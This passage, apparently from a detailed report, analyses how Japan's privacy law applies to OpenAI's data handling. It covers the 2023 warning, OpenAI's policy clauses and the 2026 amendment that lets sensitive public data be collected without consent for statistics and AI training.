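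The business must then comply with Article 28, which covers sending personal data abroad. The commission recognises the privacy regimes of the EU and the United Kingdom, but not that of the United States, so the business would have to rely on OpenAI's own safeguards. Nobori thought this would require the business to examine OpenAI's software, systems and security, which few companies could do, so most would need to obtain consent instead.

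The law firm Miyake & Partners supported the first half of this argument in May 2026, writing that generative AI providers often have access to customers' data for maintenance, log analysis or monitoring prompts, which makes the cloud rule hard to rely on. The second half is weaker, because the exemption still exists even if it is difficult to use, and a contract might secure at least some of the necessary safeguards. The firm recommends working out the legal category case by case and does not assume that consent is always necessary.

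Nobori also compared OpenAI's practice with the commission's alert. OpenAI had written on its Japanese business page that automated systems and people might review business data, partly to better understand how customers use its services. The alert had warned about uses beyond producing the response. This looks like one, and turning off training would not prevent it. This is his best point because it rests on OpenAI's own description of how it treats business customers.

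Three of his other objections concerned the general privacy policy:

- OpenAI could disclose information if it believed in good faith that a law required this. The Japanese government had told the Diet in 2019 that the APPI's exception for disclosures based on law covers only Japanese law.
- It could show personal information to a prospective buyer during a sale. The commission's guidelines allow this too, but only under a contract that protects the data, including if the sale falls through. Nobori found no such condition in OpenAI's policy.
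- It could keep information for its own legitimate business purposes, even when this did not benefit the customer.

The study group's other members were legal scholars and lawyers. He described himself as a layman who knew almost nothing about law and was writing from the viewpoint of an ordinary employee. He warned that some of his worries might be legally groundless and asked readers to correct him.

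Most of the general clauses that troubled him are still in use. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in September, keeps the good-faith disclosure clause and the one on sharing data during a sale. The retention clause has become more specific. OpenAI now promises to remove data within 30 days after a user deletes it, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties, and for data it has already de-identified.

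OpenAI's current *Data processing addendum* for business customers also commits the company to providing its privacy and security policies, and other information needed to show compliance, where data protection law requires it. Customers must make a reasonable written request, and can do so up to once a year. This would help a Japanese company assess OpenAI's safeguards, though it is much less than the inspection Nobori had in mind.

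### Storage, teenagers and advertising

Since the warning, OpenAI has opened an office in Tokyo, which Altman had said he was considering. This has not changed who is legally responsible for Japanese users' data. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy*, in the version in use in November 2026, names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco, one of the two companies the commission warned, as responsible for the data of everyone outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The office may make informal contact easier, but the commission would probably still have to address an order to California.

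In May 2025 OpenAI announced that customers would be able to store data in Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, after a similar launch in the EU, according to Daum's *OpenAI to introduce local data-storing feature in Korea*. Observers quoted in the article saw the move as part of an effort to win business and government customers. That motive is enough to explain the move without the warning, and the commission hadn't mentioned where OpenAI stores data when it issued the warning. Local storage also doesn't resolve Nobori's objections, because they concern who handles the data and for what purpose.

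OpenAI's most detailed plan for Japan concerns children. *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users*, a blueprint published in March 2026, proposes tools that estimate whether a user is under 18, with stricter default settings when the answer is uncertain. Parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off ChatGPT's memory and chat history, and receive alerts about possible danger. Turning off memory and chat history reduces the personal information ChatGPT uses, but estimating age requires OpenAI to analyse more of it, and alerts tell parents about a child's activity. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. The commission did not raise children's data in the warning, so the blueprint cannot count as a response to it.

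Advertising has more to do with the commission's instructions, because it is a purpose of use that OpenAI did not list in June 2023. OpenAI's policies for the United States and South Korea now list personalising advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, but a company can use a conversation to choose an advertisement without sharing the conversation. Under the APPI, a company may change its purpose of use only to one reasonably related to the old one. If OpenAI personalises advertisements for people in Japan, then under the commission's instruction it should tell them so in Japanese.

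In 2023 the commission told public bodies to ask whether a provider trains on what officials enter. The question applies to the Digital Agency, which planned in November 2026 to use OpenAI's service. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs unless they opt in, which would cover the agency if it uses a business version. OpenAI already had this default for its API in April 2023, before the warning. The agency would still need to settle in its contract whether OpenAI's staff may read officials' prompts to learn how customers use the service.

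## How Japan changed the consent rule in 2026

In July 2026 the Diet amended the APPI to let businesses collect sensitive personal information from public web pages without consent if they use it only to make statistics, which includes some AI development. The exception will permit much of the collection that the commission warned OpenAI about in 2023, but it has not taken effect yet.

### From the January policy to the July act

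The Personal Information Protection Commission began reviewing the APPI in November 2023, five months after the warning, because an earlier amendment required a review every three years. In February 2025 the commission suggested dropping the consent requirement for statistics. It adopted the idea in its policy of 9 January 2026, which also included plans for stricter enforcement. A note to the policy extended the exception to AI development that can be classed as making statistics.

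The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 7 April. The lower house passed it on 26 May and the upper house on 10 July, and it was promulgated on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. The governing coalition and two opposition parties voted for it in the upper house, according to *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Japanese Communist Party voted against it. Two days before the upper house vote, a committee of that house rejected an amendment that would have kept sensitive information out of the exception, according to Miyake & Partners.

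### What counts as making statistics

The new Article 2(13) defines making statistics as extracting elements from a large amount of information, analysing them, and producing information about the trends or characteristics of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and the commission's rules must list the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights.

An analysis of what 100,000 people buy would pass this test, and an assessment of one person's creditworthiness would fail it. Miyake & Partners reduce the definition to the practical question of whether the output relates to a particular person. If it does, the work fails the test even if it is called "statistics" or "AI training".

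The government told the Diet that making statistics can include AI development, but a developer has to check each stage separately. The firm expects pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, to qualify. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, might qualify if it adds general knowledge of a field such as law, but probably not if it adapts the model to one person's tastes or behaviour. A system that scores individual job applicants is outside the exception in principle.

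### The forum post under the new rule

Article 30-2(1) lets a business acquire sensitive information without consent if:

- it needs the information, and will use it only to make statistics or to supply someone else who will;
- the information is public when the business collects it;
- the business has published its name, a description of the statistics and any other details the commission requires.

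Suppose a stranger's forum post names Keiko Sato and mentions her epilepsy. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI needed her consent to collect the post unless the stranger belonged to a listed group, such as professional writers. Under the new rule, OpenAI could collect it for pre-training without her consent, whoever wrote it, once it had published the required notice. It could also collect a mention of a second illness that Sato had disclosed only to the stranger. The exception would not apply if the forum's owner had deleted the post before the crawler arrived, and it probably would not apply if the forum were members-only.

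OpenAI would then have to keep the notice up for as long as it handled the data, and would normally have to announce substantive changes in advance. It could use the post only for the statistics it had described. It could not use the post to choose advertisements for Sato or, with narrow exceptions, pass it to another company.

The exception does not cover most prompts. If a man tells ChatGPT about his mother's dementia, OpenAI would need another legal basis for acquiring her diagnosis, because it is not public. OpenAI also could not rely on the exception to have ChatGPT look up the forum post and answer a question about Sato's health, because the answer would be about her.

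### What remains of the warning's four steps

In a May newsletter on the bill, Miyake & Partners argue that developers should keep following all four steps. The exception covers information that a developer needs to handle, so in their view it does not allow developers to seek out diagnoses. They recommend filtering out as much sensitive information as possible and relying on the exception for whatever remains. They think developers should still honour requests not to collect information from a particular site.

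This is sensible advice, but the new law supports some of the steps better than others. It most strongly supports deleting sensitive information or making people unidentifiable before building the training dataset, because the developer's end result must not be information about individuals. Keeping sensitive information out at collection and reducing it soon afterwards matter less once collecting it is lawful, though both would help a developer show that it took only what it needed.

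The step on requests is the weakest, because none of the conditions for the exception gives Sato a right to have OpenAI skip the forum. The commission could still ask developers to respect such requests, as it did in 2023, but OpenAI would have a better argument for refusing.

In their July comparison, Miyake & Partners conclude that the amendment is in line with the warning. The firm is right about cleaning up data before training, which the government also favoured. But the warning began by banning the acquisition of sensitive information without consent, and the amendment goes the opposite way on that point. No known government statement links the amendment to the warning.

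### Sharing data between companies

Unlike the rule on public information, Article 30-2(5) also covers personal data that is not public. It lets a business give the data to another organisation without consent if the recipient will use it only to make statistics. A hospital could supply patients' records to an AI developer for that purpose.

Both sides must publish their names and a description of the statistics, and agree in writing that they are relying on this provision. The recipient must keep its own notice up to date and use the data only for the published purpose. It cannot use the same exception to pass the data to a third company. A recipient abroad must also have a system for meeting Japanese standards.

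Article 31-3(1) creates a corresponding route for data that does not identify anyone on its own, such as cookie identifiers and browsing histories. If the recipient can connect a browsing history to a name, similar limits apply to the combined data.

### The argument over medical records

The commission argued for the exception on the grounds that businesses increasingly want to combine and analyse data held by several companies, and that statistics with no link to particular people are unlikely to harm anyone. The second argument is convincing for a table of disease rates, but less so for the named records that somebody has to hold while making the table, or for an AI model that might repeat parts of its training data.

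On 12 May, opposition members asked the government whether a company could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without the patients' consent. The government confirmed that a company could do so if it used the histories only to make statistics. The members wanted hospitals to remove names and addresses first. The minister in charge, a former emergency doctor, agreed that nobody needs patients' names to study how images of pancreatic cancer change over time. But the government refused to require removal in every case, because many records are free text and removing these details would burden hospitals.

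It offered a narrower safeguard, under which a hospital breaks the law if it carelessly leaves in names that the recipient clearly does not need and that are easy to delete. This would work well for a spreadsheet with a column of names, but much less well for doctors' notes, where names are harder to find and the hospital could say that removing them was not easy.

Critics also pointed to an older medical data law, the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, which allows only certified operators to handle patients' records for research and development. They asked why an uncertified company should be able to get similar records under the general privacy law. The government replied that the two laws have different purposes and that requiring certification would discourage the data use it wanted to promote. This does not answer the objection, since a developer could still choose the route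 with fewer checks.

The health ministry said that meeting the exception's conditions would count in a doctor's favour but would not automatically excuse a breach of the duty of confidentiality. A cautious hospital might therefore refuse to share records even when the APPI allows it.

### Whether training removes the link to a person

Expert witnesses told the Diet that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, does not anonymise the data. Someone might later extract personal information from the model, or use membership inference, which means testing the model's responses to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the dataset contained only patients with one disease, learning that Sato was in it would reveal her diagnosis.

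The government answered that the exception requires developers to process personal information until it is no longer about individuals, a stricter standard than the APPI sets for anonymised data. It therefore considered the risk of re-identification extremely low. It also promised rules against restoring the information and said that anyone who restored it illegally would be acquiring it improperly.

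This answer assumes that training achieves what the law requires, which was the point in dispute. The government accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely lost a piece of personal information, but it decided against audits or approval before training. It added that developers who have taken reasonable technical measures do not automatically break the rules if some link to a person remains. Under that approach, OpenAI might comply with the exception even if ChatGPT occasionally revealed Sato's epilepsy.

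Technical safeguards could reduce the risk. In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send out only updates to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. The government said the commission would study such methods and encourage companies to adopt them, but the act does not require any particular one.

Committees in both houses attached 14-point resolutions to the bill. The resolutions set out what the committees expect from the commission's rules, but do not change the act. Both committees asked for reliable measures to prevent people from being identified. The lower house committee also asked the commission not to interpret "making statistics" too narrowly, while the upper house committee asked for a proper interpretation that also protected individuals' rights.

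The upper house committee went further on AI, telling the commission to consider the risk that models will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them, and to prioritize supervision of the use of sensitive information under the exception. It also asked for new medical guidelines and for monitoring of companies' public notices, including those of foreign companies.

### The draft rules of October 2026

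On 1 October the commission's secretariat produced a 53-page draft on how to implement parts of the act. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal to put the details of each data-sharing arrangement on one public web page that search engines can read and that names both parties. In a diagram, the secretariat lists web scraping as a way to acquire public sensitive information under Article 30-2(1).

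A searchable page would help journalists and regulators find out who is using the exception. It would help Sato less, because a developer's name and a general description would not tell her whether her forum post was in the data. Miyake & Partners asked in May whether it would be enough for a notice to say "pre-training a large language model", or whether a developer would have to list its types of sources. More detail would make the page more useful to people like Sato, but it might also expose trade secrets.

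The draft also adds Article 30-3, which bars contractors from using personal data they process for a client beyond what the job requires. Miyake & Partners give training a general-purpose model on a client's data as an example of a violation. In 2023, the commission had told businesses to check that AI providers would not train on their data. The new rule puts a duty on the provider as well when it is acting as a contractor.

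The secretariat put each proposal to the commission as a question and gave no date for the rules to take effect. It left the enforcement provisions and guidelines for later meetings. This was the second instalment in a series, so the commission may still change much of it.

### New orders and fines

The January policy called for looser conditions on issuing orders, so that the commission could get violations corrected sooner. The amended Article 148 will also let the commission order a company to inform the people affected. Article 148-2 lets it ask others, such as a cloud provider hosting illegally obtained data, to help stop a violation.

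The act also introduces the APPI's first administrative fines. They apply to four kinds of conduct:

- certain improper uses of personal information, such as supplying it to someone who is likely to discriminate illegally;
- acquiring personal information by deception or other wrongful means, and then using it;
- giving personal data to a third party illegally without consent;
- using or sharing data in breach of the statistics exception.

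The commission can impose a fine only if the case involves more than 1,000 people, the harm is more than slight and the company failed to take due care. The fine is based on what the company gained, so a company fined for selling personal records for ¥30 million would owe about ¥30 million. This is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to avoid the fine half the time would still profit on average. Opposition members called the fines too low and too narrow. The government called them a "small start" and promised to reconsider them in the reviews that the act requires every three years.

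Article 20(2), the consent rule behind the warning, is not on the list, so the commission could not fine OpenAI merely for taking sensitive information without consent. It could still order the company to stop. This creates an odd incentive, because a developer that relies on the exception and then misuses the data risks a fine, while one that scrapes diagnoses without relying on the exception may not, unless it also uses deception or breaks another rule on the list.

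Fining a foreign company would be harder still. The government told the Diet that it would serve payment orders through Japanese consulates and collect the money from the company's assets in Japan. It admitted that collection would be difficult if the company had no assets there. OpenAI's Tokyo office would make collection easier only if the company that owed the fine had assets in Japan.

### What is in force

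| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions for preparing the cabinet orders and rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some penalty provisions, including up to ¥100,000 for lying to certain data brokers about who will receive personal data and why |
| A date the cabinet will choose, no later than 16 July 2028 | The main amendments, including the statistics exception, the duties on contractors and the administrative fines |

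On 5 December 2026, only the preparatory provisions were in force. The fines will not apply to anything a company did before they take effect, so the commission cannot fine OpenAI for training its existing models. Until the statistics exception takes effect, OpenAI needs Sato's consent to take her diagnosis from the stranger's post.
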